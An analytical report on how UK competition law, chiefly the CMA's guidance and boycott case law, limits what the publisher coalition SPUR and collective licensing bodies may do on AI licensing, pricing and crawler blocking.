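The tribunal also objected to the disclosure of parts of a potential entrant's launch plans. This matters for SPUR because the BBC and the Telegraph had no AI deals when SPUR launched. If a Telegraph executive told a counterpart at the Guardian when the Telegraph planned to start selling AI licences, and to whom, both publishers could be at risk even if neither executive mentioned a fee.

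A single conversation can be enough to break competition law. The CMA cites the Balmoral Tanks case, in which the infringement was a one-off exchange at a meeting in July 2012. A business that receives sensitive information and knows its content is presumed to act on it, unless it makes its objection clear to the others or reports the contact to the authorities.

### From a shared definition to a shared price

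Now suppose the Albion, the Beacon and the Courier begin to cooperate through a coalition like SPUR, in four steps.

#### A shared definition of a billable use

The papers first agree to count one use for every answer for which the AI company's system loads a paper's articles, even if the answer doesn't credit the paper. In an ordinary month, the system loads the Beacon's articles for 400,000 answers but credits the Beacon in only 100,000. At 0.5p a use, the Beacon would earn £2,000 under this rule and £500 if only credited answers counted.

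Agreeing on this definition is probably lawful because it does not oblige any paper to charge by use. A paper can instead charge 2p for each credited answer and earn the same £2,000. The agreement resembles the electricity distributors' terms for settling accounts. It would become riskier if "billable" came to mean that every member had to send a bill.

#### A recommended charging unit

Next, the coalition recommends that its members charge per answer instead of charging a flat fee or a fee per page, but it doesn't suggest a rate. Of the four steps, this is the closest to what SPUR has said it might do, and it requires an assessment of its effects on competition.

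Someone could argue that the recommendation is already a restriction by object, because it discourages the flat fee, in effect a discount for heavy users, and the CMA treats the coordination of "other trading conditions" as possible cartel conduct alongside price-fixing. But publishers can use a common unit and still compete on price. Advertisers commonly buy online space by the thousand impressions (views of an advertisement), at widely varying rates. David Buttle of SPUR drew the same comparison when he told Langer that he expects the licensing market to count and price in usage events. A common unit would also make it easier for AI companies to compare offers, which the CMA counts as a benefit of standard terms.

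The argument against treating the recommendation as a restriction by object is stronger if members feel free to ignore it. Its effects would then depend on how many publishers followed it and whether AI companies could still get a flat fee. If publishers all quote in pence per answer, their prices are easier to compare, but they can also more easily notice when one undercuts the others. Private contracts and a fast-changing market would make this monitoring harder.

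A binding promise to charge only per answer would be far riskier legally and might well be a restriction by object. The coalition could avoid most of the risk by describing all three methods, explaining what data each one needs, and recommending none. This neutral description would bring most of the practical benefit, so the coalition would struggle to show that a recommendation was indispensable, as the section 9 exemption requires.

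#### A recommended minimum rate

The coalition then recommends a minimum price of 0.4p per answer. The Beacon had been willing to go down to 0.25p to win a longer contract. The AI company would have paid £1,000 in an ordinary month at that price, but pays £1,600 at the recommended minimum.

Recommending a rate is a restriction by object, even if the rate isn't binding. Recommending a formula could have the same result. If SPUR advised members to charge for the advertising income they lose on each AI answer, papers with similar advertising rates would arrive at similar prices. SPUR should therefore be wary of turning the "fair value" in its open letter into a formula.

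The CMA lets standards bodies announce the maximum total royalty for the patents in a technical standard. Publishers might cite this to defend sharing views on pricing, but a maximum protects buyers. The patents also complement one another, because a manufacturer needs all of them to follow the standard, whereas one newspaper's report can often replace another's. The CMA adds that businesses must not use such announcements as cover for fixing the price of substitutes.

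#### An exchange of planned offers

In the last step, the coalition makes no recommendation. After a meeting, the Albion's commercial director mentions to her counterpart at the Beacon that she will ask for 0.6p an answer when her contract comes up for renewal next month. The Beacon had planned to offer 0.4p. It now knows that it can ask for 0.59p and still undercut the Albion, which would raise its ordinary monthly bill from £1,600 to £2,360.

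This is also a restriction by object, even though the Beacon promised nothing and may have said nothing. That would still be true if the Albion's director was bluffing, because the CMA treats deliberately misleading information as particularly likely to influence a rival.

### What members can learn from existing deals

The Guardian and the Financial Times have signed deals with OpenAI and Google, and other SPUR members would like to know the terms. Some facts are already public, such as that a deal exists or, as Langer reported, that Le Monde's AI deals guarantee it a minimum payment. The fee, the renewal date and the AI company's latest offer are not public, and sharing them could raise competition concerns.

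A deal's terms are unlikely to be safe to share just because the deal is old. The CMA says information can safely count as historic if it is several times older than the average contract in the industry. If AI licences typically lasted two years, a fee might have to be six years old or more to count as historic, but the market has not existed that long. The European Commission has treated some data as historic after one year, but only in other industries and depending on the facts.

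Publishers can fairly complain that OpenAI knows what it pays every publisher, while each publisher knows only its own fee. The CMA accepts that exchanging information can correct such imbalances and make markets more efficient, but this does not mean that publishers may show one another their contracts. The CMA generally considers it unnecessary to exchange individual figures for benchmarking, because an independent firm can collect them and publish a combined result.

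With so few deals, even a combined figure could reveal too much. Suppose three publishers have sold the same rights to Google and an independent firm reports an average fee of £3 million (again, an invented figure). A publisher that received £2 million can work out that the other two averaged £3.5 million. The firm would need to include more publishers or publish a wide range instead of an average.

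An AI company might volunteer information about a rival publisher's terms. If OpenAI tells the Telegraph that the Guardian accepted a lower fee, the Telegraph may take that into account in its own negotiation, but it should not ask the Guardian to confirm it. The CMA, citing *Lexon*, says a rival's confirmation is more reliable and removes more uncertainty, because a customer has a reason to play its suppliers off against each other.

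A problem is more likely when several members receive an offer at once. Google has been testing payments to publishers whose work contributes to its AI answers, and Abu-Fadel notes that this programme is separate from SPUR. If SPUR members in the test discussed with one another whether they meant to accept, they would be exchanging information about their future commercial strategies.

Some of the people most useful to SPUR know confidential terms, as Buttle does from his work for the Financial Times. Digiday welcomed the Associated Press as a founding member for its expertise in how news content is valued and licensed. Nothing suggests that either has improperly disclosed anything, but when SPUR compares pricing methods, its experts will have to leave out the figures they learned from.

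### Whether tracking data could reveal prices

Rivals learn nothing from usage reports as long as each publisher sees only its own, as SPUR's June profile provides. Pooling the reports could raise competition concerns, because a rival could combine a publisher's usage count with its income to work out its price. If a shared dashboard showed that the Beacon's articles had appeared in 400,000 answers, and its accounts showed £2,000 of AI income for the same month, any rival could calculate the rate of 0.5p per answer. In a similar CMA example, a city's luxury hotels exchange their current occupancy rates and revenues, which allows them to deduce one another's prices. That exchange would probably be a restriction by object.

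An exchange of pooled counts without income figures would more likely need an assessment of its effects on competition. The CMA takes that approach in an example where three companies share much of their cost data but cannot deduce one another's prices. Because they hold 80% of a stable, concentrated market, the exchange probably still restricts competition. Recent counts for each AI customer would be riskier than old totals for the whole industry, because they would show a publisher where its rivals were gaining or losing business. Real-time reporting makes the data more useful to publishers but more sensitive if it reaches a competitor.

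An intermediary that handles reports and payments for many publishers might offer them a tool that suggests what to charge. If the tool used the publishers' confidential rates, it could coordinate their prices without any of them meeting. Competition lawyers call this arrangement "hub and spoke", because rivals exchange information through a company that deals with all of them. The CMA warns that such a shared pricing tool could amount to collusion, and that businesses remain responsible for prices an algorithm sets. A tool that used only public rates, or only the publisher's own data, would be much safer.

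### Public statements about price

Publishers can also coordinate through speeches and interviews. The CMA accepts that public information often helps customers, so a publisher may put its rates on its website, where any AI company can read and accept them. It is more suspicious when a business makes an announcement that doesn't commit it to anything but lets competitors know what it would like them to do.

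The CMA gives the example of three retailers facing rising costs, one of which should not say publicly that the sector will stay profitable as long as the other two also raise their prices. The equivalent for publishers would be a chief executive telling a conference that her company would stop accepting flat fees if its rivals did the same. She could safely say that her company had already stopped accepting them.

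SPUR's leaders often speak in public, including about pricing methods. Buttle described Le Monde's deal with OpenAI as "basically a risk mitigation deal from the other side" and said it gave only an illusion of control. This was an opinion about an agreement already signed. According to Langer, he also argued that publishers can take the money on offer and still join SPUR, which is not a call to hold out for a different structure.

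### Limits on joint lobbying

SPUR's founders said in their open letter that they would work with policymakers on a "modern regulatory framework". Publishers already lobby together. Rijo (2026) reported in *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* on a joint appeal ahead of a summit in Montreal on 29 and 30 October. The groups backed SPUR's tracking standard and wanted a pledge in the summit's declaration.

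Competitors may lawfully ask a government for a new law, but what they tell one another while preparing the request may breach competition law. In the CMA's example, a group of competitors expects stricter regulation of its products and meets regularly to agree a common position. The members may exchange historic information about the regulated features of their existing products. They may not discuss products in development or how they would respond to one another's moves. If such discussions led them to agree not to offer anything better than the law required, the agreement would be a restriction by object.

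News publishers could therefore combine old figures on lost traffic in a joint submission. They should not tell one another what they would charge if the law changed, or agree to offer AI companies only what a new law would require. Government support would not protect publishers who did so, because the Chapter I prohibition exempts exchanges that the law requires but not those that a public authority merely encourages.

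### Safeguards

The CMA recommends several precautions that would suit SPUR:

- Members share only old or combined figures, and only those the project needs.
- An independent firm collects any sensitive data under a confidentiality agreement and returns only combined results.
- Someone checks the agenda before each meeting, and a competition lawyer attends.
- SPUR circulates accurate minutes soon afterwards, and members correct them if necessary.

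If a member starts to discuss its fees anyway, the others should object at once and have the objection recorded, because staying silent and ignoring the information is not enough. If the discussion continues, they should leave and make the reason clear to everyone present.

A publisher can also use a "clean team", a small group of employees who handle sensitive data and have no part in its commercial operations. This would be awkward for SPUR, because the people who understand AI licensing best are often the ones who negotiate the deals. Technical staff could write the definitions, lawyers could write the model clauses, and the negotiators could comment on drafts that are already public.

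If SPUR ever published benchmarks, it should consider making them available to everyone. In an example about shortages of medical products, the CMA suggests opening a data-sharing scheme to producers outside the trade association so that they are not at a disadvantage. Public benchmarks would help small publishers that are not members, and AI companies could use them too.

SPUR does not appear to have published a competition policy, and the law does not require it to, but other organisations routinely publish theirs. STM's *Competition and Antitrust Compliance Policy* (2024), written for a trade association of academic publishers, makes members, officers, staff and consultants responsible for compliance. It also warns that even the appearance of improper behaviour can lead to legal proceedings. The CHERI Alliance's *Statement of competition compliance* (2024), from a group that promotes a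 computer security technology, applies to guests at its meetings as well as to members. SPUR needs rules that also cover consultants and guests, since it relies on consultants and invites technology companies to its events.

GovStack's *Compliance with competition law guidelines*, written for a group that develops specifications for government software, bars members from discussing prices, terms of sale and "pricing methods or formulas". SPUR could not adopt that rule and still take a view on pricing structures, as it plans to. It could instead have a lawyer approve a neutral paper on the possible methods, and forbid members from telling each other which method they plan to use.

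## Publishers blocking AI crawlers together

Any publisher can block an AI company's crawler by naming it in robots.txt, a public file of instructions that crawlers may ignore, or by setting its servers to refuse the crawler's requests. Digiday reasoned that even a big brand cannot force OpenAI or Google to accept its terms alone, but that dozens of publishers "moving in lockstep" on such blocks might. Scott Messer, a media consultant, told Digiday that publishers should treat enforcement as a shared project and apply "steadily mounting pressure from all sides".

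A joint block would be effective because the publishers promise one another to hold out, but that promise also makes it legally risky. Suppose the Albion, the Beacon and the Courier, the fictional newspapers from the pricing examples, all block the same AI company. The company's engineers would see the same error messages whether or not the papers had agreed to act together. If each paper decided alone, the company can regain the Courier's articles by making it a better offer, and the other two must then reconsider their own blocks. If the three have promised to hold out, the Courier will refuse the offer, and the company must satisfy all of them or go without their articles.

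### Authority on collective boycotts

A collective boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with another business. A leading European case involved Akcenta, a Czech currency-exchange firm that needed current accounts at Slovak banks to serve its customers in Slovakia. Three banks, which thought Akcenta was reducing their profits, jointly closed its accounts and decided not to open new ones. The Slovak competition authority fined them about €10.2 million in total. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Judgment in Case C-68/12* (2013), found that the agreement restricted competition by object.

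Akcenta was both a customer and a competitor of the banks, much like an AI company that needs publishers' articles and competes with them for readers. One bank argued that the employee who attended the crucial meeting had no authority to commit it, but the court said this did not matter. A publisher therefore could not escape liability by arguing that it had sent only an engineer to a SPUR meeting.

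The CMA and UK courts still generally follow EU competition rulings made before the end of 2020. The CMA treats a joint purchasing arrangement meant to harm or exclude a competitor as a restriction by object. It cites a 1998 European Commission decision against pipe makers that planned to eliminate a rival, Powerpipe, partly by boycotting its suppliers.

British legal authority is more limited and less consistent. Cityhook, a company with new technology for undersea cables, complained in 2002 that established cable firms were boycotting it through a trade association. Mondaq's *An unappealing prospect* explains that the association focused on technical and safety issues, so it was not an obvious place for a cartel. The Office of Fair Trading, the CMA's predecessor, closed the case as a low priority, partly because a collective boycott was not a "hardcore" infringement, according to Mondaq's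 *The Cityhook saga continues*. This offers publishers little reassurance, because the office was deciding how to use its resources, and both the Akcenta ruling and the CMA's guidance came later.

Some AI companies may be customers of publishers but not competitors. A joint refusal to license articles to them would still carry a high risk, because the CMA also treats agreements to limit sales as restrictions by object.

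### Telling a joint refusal from separate ones

A dispute over Turf TV, a channel that showed live horse racing in betting shops, shows that courts look for proof of collusion. The channel's owner, Amalgamated Racing, accused four bookmakers of agreeing not to buy it. One of them, Coral, signed up around 22 December 2007, followed by Ladbrokes on 1 January and William Hill on 11 January. The bookmakers could have been abandoning an agreement, or each could have been reacting to a rival's decision. Olswang's *Turf TV Part 2* (2008) reported that the High Court dismissed the claim in *Bookmakers' Afternoon Greyhound Services Ltd & Ors v Amalgamated Racing Ltd* (2008) because Amalgamated Racing had not proved that the bookmakers colluded.

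The judge quoted earlier rulings that companies rarely leave a clear record of collusion. A court may therefore infer collusion from a series of coincidences that have no other plausible explanation, and even a single piece of evidence can be enough. Parallel behaviour can itself be strong evidence if it leads to conditions that are not normal for the market.

Amalgamated Racing listed 37 meetings for which there was no record of what the bookmakers had discussed. But its lawyers had questioned witnesses about only six of them, and the judge refused to assume that the bookmakers had colluded at the other 31.

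Both sides accepted that bookmakers could discuss the industry's attitude to Turf TV at trade meetings, and could be hostile to it. Amalgamated Racing complained that individual companies had revealed their own intentions. On that view, SPUR's members may discuss the harm that unlicensed crawling does to journalism, but they should not tell one another which crawlers they plan to block or when. The judge did not have to rule on whether general discussion was allowed, because neither side disputed it, so SPUR should not rely too heavily on that point.

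If several SPUR members blocked the same AI company, evidence like this would help to show whether they had agreed to do it:

| Evidence | Suggests separate decisions | Suggests a joint decision |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Publishers block on different dates, or soon after the same public event | They block on the same day for no public reason |
| Internal papers | Each publisher estimates its own costs and benefits | The estimates assume that named rivals will block too |
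| Self-interest | Blocking makes sense even if rivals stay open | Blocking makes sense only if rivals join in |
| Meetings | Minutes show a discussion of technical tools | A member told the others what it would do |
| Changes of mind | A publisher unblocks the crawler when it gets a good offer | Other publishers complain that it broke ranks |

### Testing defences against scrapers

Some SPUR members are testing their websites' defences by attacking their own sites as a scraper would, to see which protections work. Sharing the results is probably lawful, because a rival could not learn any publisher's prices or plans from a finding that one tool stopped most disguised crawlers and another stopped few. If the results were published, publishers outside SPUR could also use them and would not be at a disadvantage.

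The CMA's example about counterfeit goods supports this kind of cooperation. In it, a brand owner finds social media accounts selling fakes under her brand. Her lawyers ask one platform to remove an account and block the seller from opening new ones, and they give it identifying details such as the seller's name and IP address. She then asks for the platforms to share those details with others, so that the seller cannot move elsewhere. The CMA sees no restriction by object, because the aim is to stop counterfeit sales and the information is unlikely to be competitively sensitive. Any sensitive information the platforms share must be necessary to identify the counterfeiter, and they should document the exchange.

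SPUR's members could similarly share the IP addresses of a crawler disguised as an ordinary reader. But the example covers only exchanging information, not agreement between the platforms on whom to ban. A publisher that receives a list of suspect addresses should decide for itself which to block. It is also much harder to tell whether a crawler is legitimate than whether a handbag is fake, because an AI company may have a licence from one publisher and a dispute with another.

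### The letters to Common Crawl

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that keeps a huge archive of web pages, which AI companies use to train their models. On 29 April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body for newspapers and magazines, wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that the publishers had opted out of the archive, and that the Alliance urged Common Crawl to honour their requests to remove the content of dozens of websites from it.

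In June another American group, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease and desist letter. The group demanded that the archive stop scraping publishers' content and remove protected material from its datasets, according to *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* (Southern, 2026).

US law would be the first concern for these groups, but a British trade body could probably send a similar letter without breaching the Chapter I prohibition. In the April letter, the groups asked Common Crawl to respect choices the publishers had already made. The letter did not require any publisher to opt out, or stop one from changing its mind and licensing its archive.

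The risk would be higher if a trade body had first persuaded its members to opt out together, or if publishers agreed to stop doing business with any company that supplied web data to a particular AI developer. The second arrangement would be uncomfortably close to the boycott of Powerpipe's suppliers.

### Leaving Google's crawlers

Google's AI Mode answers questions directly, so users may never visit the sites that supplied the information. By July 2026 some publishers were considering blocking Google's crawlers in response (Chang, 2026, *Google AI search reshapes traffic as publishers weigh blocking crawlers*). Digiday noted that most of them are still holding back because they depend on search.

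That dependence makes a joint exit tempting, because it could be profitable even though leaving alone would not be. Suppose each of the three fictional papers earns £100,000 a month from readers who arrive through Google. If the Albion leaves alone, it loses the £100,000, and Google can still answer most questions about the news from the Beacon and the Courier. If all three leave, Google's answers get worse, and it might offer each paper £120,000 a month to come back.

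For the same reason, a simultaneous exit would look suspicious. Each paper would have to explain why it gave up £100,000 a month without knowing what the others would do. The Albion might have a good answer, such as that it earns most of its income from subscriptions or had concluded that its search income was disappearing anyway. But if it wrote in its board papers that leaving makes sense "provided the Beacon does too", the CMA would want to know how it expected to learn what the Beacon would do.

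Turning off only Google's AI features would look less suspicious, because a publisher could do it without leaving ordinary search. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) covered a public call in July for publishers to opt out of AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. If hundreds of publishers opted out in the week the option became available, its release would explain why they acted at the same time, but publishers should still not agree to opt out together.

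### The October letter on deceptive bots

In "Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots", published in Press Gazette on 16 October 2026, Tobitt (2026) reported that the bosses of eight national newspapers had signed a letter urging the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill in Parliament. Despite its headline, the article describes a request for legislation rather than an agreement to block. The signatories included the chief executives of the Guardian, the Financial Times and the Daily Mail and the editor of the Telegraph.

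The Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill would make bots that visit UK websites declare who operates them, how to contact the operator and why it wants the content. Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, introduced it in June with help from the News Media Association, an industry body. Nothing in the report suggests that the signatories promised to block any bot, or to do anything if the bill failed.

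Competitors are allowed to lobby together for a law, so the letter raises little concern under competition law. The bill would let website owners identify bots and block those whose operators will not pay, but each owner would still have to decide which ones to block. Publishers would have less reason to coordinate, because each could see who was visiting its site and why.

### The defence that publishers are resisting unlicensed copying

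Publishers' best defence of a joint block is that it restricts no lawful trade. On this argument, an AI company that copies articles without a licence it needs has no right to them, and competition law should not protect its access. Blocking its crawler only enforces the copyright each publisher already has.

The Slovak banks made a similar argument. They said that Akcenta was operating illegally because it had no Slovak licence, and that they had met only to warn one another about this and protect their clients. According to a presentation on the case by Nosa, Akcenta had a licence from the Czech central bank, and evidence from raids on the banks disproved their account of the meetings. The EU court considered Akcenta's alleged illegality irrelevant. It said that public authorities, not private companies or their associations, must ensure that businesses obey the law.

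Publishers could reasonably argue that their case is different. A publisher that blocks an unlicensed crawler is protecting its own property from the crawling it objects to, whereas the banks were not the victims of Akcenta's missing licence and punished the company by withdrawing a service they could lawfully have provided. The law firm Kinstellar thought the judgment might leave some leeway for a company that formally challenged the legality of its competitor's operations, but it doubted that even a well-meant joint exclusion would win approval.

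This distinction is less useful to publishers because the law on AI copying is unclear. Publishers and AI developers disagree about which uses need a licence, and the answer may depend on where the copying took place and whether it was for training or grounding. UK law allows some copying without permission, including computer analysis for non-commercial research by people with lawful access to a work. If publishers jointly blocked every AI crawler, they would probably stop some lawful copying as well as unlawful copying. They would also be deciding a disputed legal question in their own favour and jointly enforcing that decision.

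Even a court ruling that AI companies need licences would not justify every agreement publishers might want to make. An agreement to block a crawler that copies unlawfully at least targets the copying, but refusing together to license the crawler's operator until it pays for past use would restrict future trade that a licence would make lawful. Each publisher can set that condition alone and can sue for infringement, so it is hard to see why the agreement would be indispensable, as the section 9 exemption requires.

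### Why a temporary boycott is easier for buyers

In one of the CMA's examples, seven large retail chains negotiate together for an extra rebate from a confectionery maker. When talks stall, their alliance asks them to stop ordering the products under discussion, and each chain decides for itself which ones to drop. They resume ordering once they have a deal. The CMA does not consider this a restriction by object and thinks it unlikely to harm competition. Publishers might argue that they should likewise be able to suspend an AI company's access while they negotiate.

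Some of the reasoning would apply to publishers that block AI crawlers together. A block that covered only the articles under negotiation and ended with the talks would do less harm than a permanent one. It would also matter whether the AI company could get similar news elsewhere.

But the retailers had advantages that SPUR's members lack. The chains operated in different areas and did not compete for customers, while the Guardian and the Telegraph compete with each other. The alliance bought no more than 18% of the products in any relevant market, so the manufacturer had plenty of other customers. The alliance also negotiated openly for its members, which helps distinguish lawful joint purchasing from a buyers' cartel. SPUR says it leaves negotiations to its members, so a joint block would not be part of any joint negotiation.

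The effect on price also differs, because buyers who hold out together usually want a lower price, which retailers may pass on to shoppers, while sellers usually want a higher one. The CMA mentions that a supplier may respond to a buyers' alliance by threatening to stop deliveries, but it does not say that competing suppliers may make that threat together.

In 2009, the Court of Appeal allowed the racecourses behind Turf TV to sell their television rights jointly. The racecourses sold these rights only to their own company, as Out-Law's *Racecourse price agreements did not break competition law, says Court of Appeal* explains. This withheld the rights from an established buyer, but it also brought a second buyer into the market. A joint block on AI crawlers would not bring in a new buyer, and publishers already have several.

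## Joint licences sold by UK collecting bodies

British newspapers that compete for readers have sold some of their rights together for 30 years. A company that wants to email press cuttings to its staff can buy one licence from NLA Media Access (the NLA), a collective licensing body owned by newspaper publishers, instead of negotiating separately with the Guardian, the Telegraph and the Financial Times. The NLA charges a joint price of the kind that competition law normally forbids. SPUR says it is not a collective licensing body itself, but several of its members helped to create the NLA.

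### NLA Media Access

The NLA dates from 1996 and represents more than 14,000 newspaper, magazine, newswire and website brands. According to InPublishing's *NLA Media Access*, seven national newspaper companies founded it. Surf Wiki's *NLA media access* lists eight founders with equal shares, including the Financial Times, Guardian Media Group, the Daily Telegraph and Associated Newspapers, which publishes the Daily Mail. That list includes three of SPUR's five original founders, but not the other two, the BBC and Sky. The owner of Associated Newspapers joined SPUR's board in November.

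Each publisher gives the NLA a mandate to license certain uses of its titles, but can stay out of a particular licence. The PPA, a trade body for magazine publishers, reported that when the NLA began selling an option to view articles for up to a year, it offered content from over 300 publishers but not the Financial Times. Customers can also ask a publisher directly for permission.

NLA Media Access bases its fees mainly on the customer's size and the amount of copying. Under its *Details of Licensing Scheme* (2026), the basic licence allows occasional copying from every national newspaper and five regional ones, and costs £398 a year for a business with 25 staff and a turnover of £7 million. Regular emailing of cuttings costs 16.6p a copy, so a business that sends 25 newspaper articles to 10 people every fortnight pays another £1,079 a year. The rate is the same for the Guardian as for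 the Telegraph, so the customer cannot save money by switching between them.

The NLA passes all its revenue to publishers after covering its costs. InPublishing puts the latest annual figure at more than £50 million. NLA Media Access's 2013 *About the NLA* put the publishers' share at 80% of revenue.

Customers have few alternatives. One buyer awarded the NLA a contract without inviting other bids because the NLA was "the only supplier to provide this specific service", according to Stotles' *NLA Media Access (Licencing) 2026*. Even the Intellectual Property Office, the government agency that regulates collective licensing bodies, buys an NLA licence because it would otherwise infringe copyright, according to its contract notice, *NLA Media Access (26/27)* (2026).

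### The Copyright Licensing Agency

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells blanket licences to companies, public bodies, schools and universities, covering books, journals, magazines and some websites. Its general counsel, Serena Dederding, explained its structure to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Four organisations own the CLA. One represents authors, two represent visual artists, and the fourth, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), represents more than 4,500 publishers. The CLA is non-profit and distributes its licence revenue through these owners.

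Four publishing trade associations, including the PPA, own PLS. A small magazine therefore has little direct say over the price of its work, but it avoids the cost of finding customers and negotiating with them.

### The AI licences on offer

Some of the CLA's AI licences are for businesses that use AI tools. The PPA describes one for commercial text and data mining (computer analysis of large collections of text) and another for staff who put published material into AI prompts. The workplace terms let a company's own communications team summarise press coverage of a new product for its partners, but don't let a media monitoring service do the same for a client, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*.

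The CLA's generative AI licence is aimed at businesses that build AI systems. PLS began inviting publishers to join in March 2026, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*. Publishers, including digital news publishers, opt in and choose what to put in an online store built by the CLA. Developers pay a fee to use the store's content for training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and grounding. The CLA also offers indemnity and says the scheme is designed to work alongside publishers' direct deals.

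The licence covers text only. As of December 2025, the two visual artists' organisations had not joined because they could not tell whether an AI company had taken an image from a book, a website or somewhere else.

The CLA does not appear to have published a price or named a buyer. It was in early talks with AI companies when the scheme launched. Existing deals are a poor guide to the price because their terms vary so much. Ed Newton-Rex, founder of the non-profit Fairly Trained, told the Lords committee that HarperCollins had licensed books for $5,000 each, while his former employer, Stability AI, had shared revenue with an audio company in return for 800,000 songs.

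Demand is also uncertain. Tom West, chief executive of PLS, expects the largest AI companies to want niche material that they would struggle to license from many separate owners. Dederding reported interest from ordinary businesses that want to train small models for their own use. But DACS, a visual artists' organisation, contacted almost every company that makes image generators, and many preferred to wait for the government to decide its copyright policy.

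The NLA was considering a separate AI licence in March, but its price list for the year from April contains no fee for AI developers. In October it launched a free service that pools traffic data from participating publishers' websites to find scrapers (Brooker, 2026, *Free AI-scraping detection service to help publishers sign or sue*). When it finds them, the NLA will help publishers seek licences or go to court. Henry Jones, its chief executive, said a scraper might get away with mistreating one publisher, but the NLA was "well placed to go after" one that did the same to 14,000 titles.

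Pooling data to identify a scraper is much less risky under competition law than agreeing what to charge it. If the NLA negotiated a single fee for competing publishers, that would be joint selling. The NLA already sells ordinary businesses an indemnity for up to six years of past unlicensed copying, at its current rates. It could not simply extend this indemnity to AI companies, because it has no AI rate to apply.

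None of SPUR's founders appears to have announced that it has joined the CLA's generative AI licence. The Guardian and the Financial Times need it less than a small magazine does, since both have sold licences directly to OpenAI.

### The rules on joint selling

Part 7 of the CMA's guidance covers agreements between competitors to sell, distribute or promote their products together. Joint selling at a joint price is likely to be a restriction by object, because it can remove price competition between the sellers. This remains true even if the sellers can also sell alone, as long as the agreement leads them to coordinate the prices they charge some of their customers. The CLA's willingness to let publishers make direct deals is therefore not a complete defence.

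#### Entering a market together

The CMA makes an exception for agreements that are objectively necessary for a business to enter a market. The business must have been unable to enter alone or with fewer partners, for example because it lacked money, staff or technology. The parties are then not competitors in that market, so the agreement does not restrict competition between them.

In the guidance's example, four laundries each have 3% of the market in a large city. None can serve hotels and hospitals on its own, because those customers need longer opening hours and deliveries over a wider area. The laundries set up a call centre, buy vans and charge these customers a common price, but still compete for local households. The CMA sees no apparent problem, because the project needs all four laundries and the common price is indispensable to it.

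Many small publishers are in a similar position. A gardening magazine has little chance of getting a meeting with OpenAI, and its archive may be worth less than the cost of negotiating a contract. But the laundry project would fail if one of the four left, whereas a store with thousands of titles could lose almost any one of them and still operate. PLS would have to argue that buyers want a large collection and that a much smaller group could not have attracted them. That seems plausible, but evidence from buyers would make the argument much stronger.

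The exception would do little to protect a joint AI price among national newspapers, because the Guardian and the Financial Times have already entered the market alone and the Telegraph probably could. Adding them to a scheme for small publishers would make it more attractive to AI companies, but harder to defend as a way to help businesses that could not sell alone enter the market.

#### The 15% guide

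The CMA thinks joint sellers are unlikely to have market power if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 15%, and that an agreement within this limit would probably qualify for the section 9 exemption if it did restrict competition. But the 15% limit applies only to agreements that do not restrict competition by object, so the four laundries still had to justify their common price even though their combined share was only 12%.

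The guide would be more useful to publishers that shared a sales service but set their own prices. Ten regional publishers with a combined share of 12% could offer their archives in one online store, under one contract, with a separate price for each archive. An AI developer would get most of the convenience of a joint licence and could still leave out a publisher that charged too much.

#### The exemption for joint sellers

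The CMA looks for significant contributions of capital, technology or other assets from joint sellers that need the section 9 exemption, and thinks a sales agency without any investment is unlikely to qualify. The CLA's content store and the article database that the NLA provides to media monitoring firms are investments of the right kind.

The joint price is harder to justify. The CMA would accept price-fixing as indispensable only in exceptional circumstances. A collective licensing body can point out that a blanket licence needs a single price, since a customer who must negotiate with every publisher gains little from one licence. It would still have to show that customers need a blanket licence and that a store pricing each title separately would not be enough. Under the guidance on joint bids for contracts, a bid is less worrying if the customer asked for it, so a request from AI developers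 for one licence at one price would help the body's case.

Competitors that sell jointly may share only the information they need to do so. Some of the companies that co-founded the NLA now sit on SPUR's board. If the NLA develops an AI licence, its staff should set the fee using data that the publishers do not see, and the publishers' representatives should not discuss it at SPUR.

### How collective licensing can be lawful

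Collective licensing bodies have no general exemption from the Chapter I prohibition. They rely on the courts' acceptance that owners can license some rights effectively only as a group. Rules also limit how these bodies can use the power that collective licensing gives them.

#### The Tournier case

The leading European authority is *Ministère public v Tournier* (1989), which concerned SACEM, the French collective licensing body for music. A nightclub owner complained that SACEM charged too much and would license only its whole repertoire, although clubs mostly wanted foreign music. The Court of Justice held that such bodies pursue a legitimate aim when they protect their members' rights against users, and that their contracts with users restrict competition only if the contracts go further than that aim requires.

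The court applied this test to the blanket licence and found that SACEM could refuse to offer a licence for only part of its repertoire, unless a partial licence would protect its members just as well without raising the cost of managing contracts and monitoring use.

This reasoning applies to a songwriter, who cannot check what thousands of nightclubs play, and to a small publisher whose articles might end up in thousands of businesses' AI tools. It is less persuasive for the Guardian, which can negotiate with a handful of large AI developers by itself.

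SPUR's tracking standard could make a compulsory blanket licence even harder to defend. If AI companies reported every use of every article, a collective licensing body could bill for 10 titles almost as cheaply as for 10,000. A developer that wanted only business news could then cite *Tournier* to argue that the body should license the business titles separately.

The court also said that a dominant body may be abusing its position if it charges appreciably more than its counterparts in other member states and cannot justify the difference. A similar case in the UK would fall under the Chapter II prohibition. Comparing AI licence prices in this way would be difficult at present because few of them are public.

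#### The 2016 regulations

The Collective Management of Copyright (EU Directive) Regulations 2016, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, protect the members and customers of collecting bodies. Members can choose which rights or types of work to hand over, and the body can require no more than six months' notice to withdraw them. It must act in its members' best interests and normally has to pay them within nine months of the end of the financial year in which it collected the money.

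A collecting body must negotiate with customers in good faith and base its terms on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. Its fees must be reasonable in relation to the economic value of the use. These duties resemble fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, but they do not apply to a publisher that licenses only its own articles.

The regulations control how a collective licensing body behaves. They do not make a price agreement lawful if competition law prohibits it, so SPUR could not start fixing fees merely by registering as a collective licensing body.

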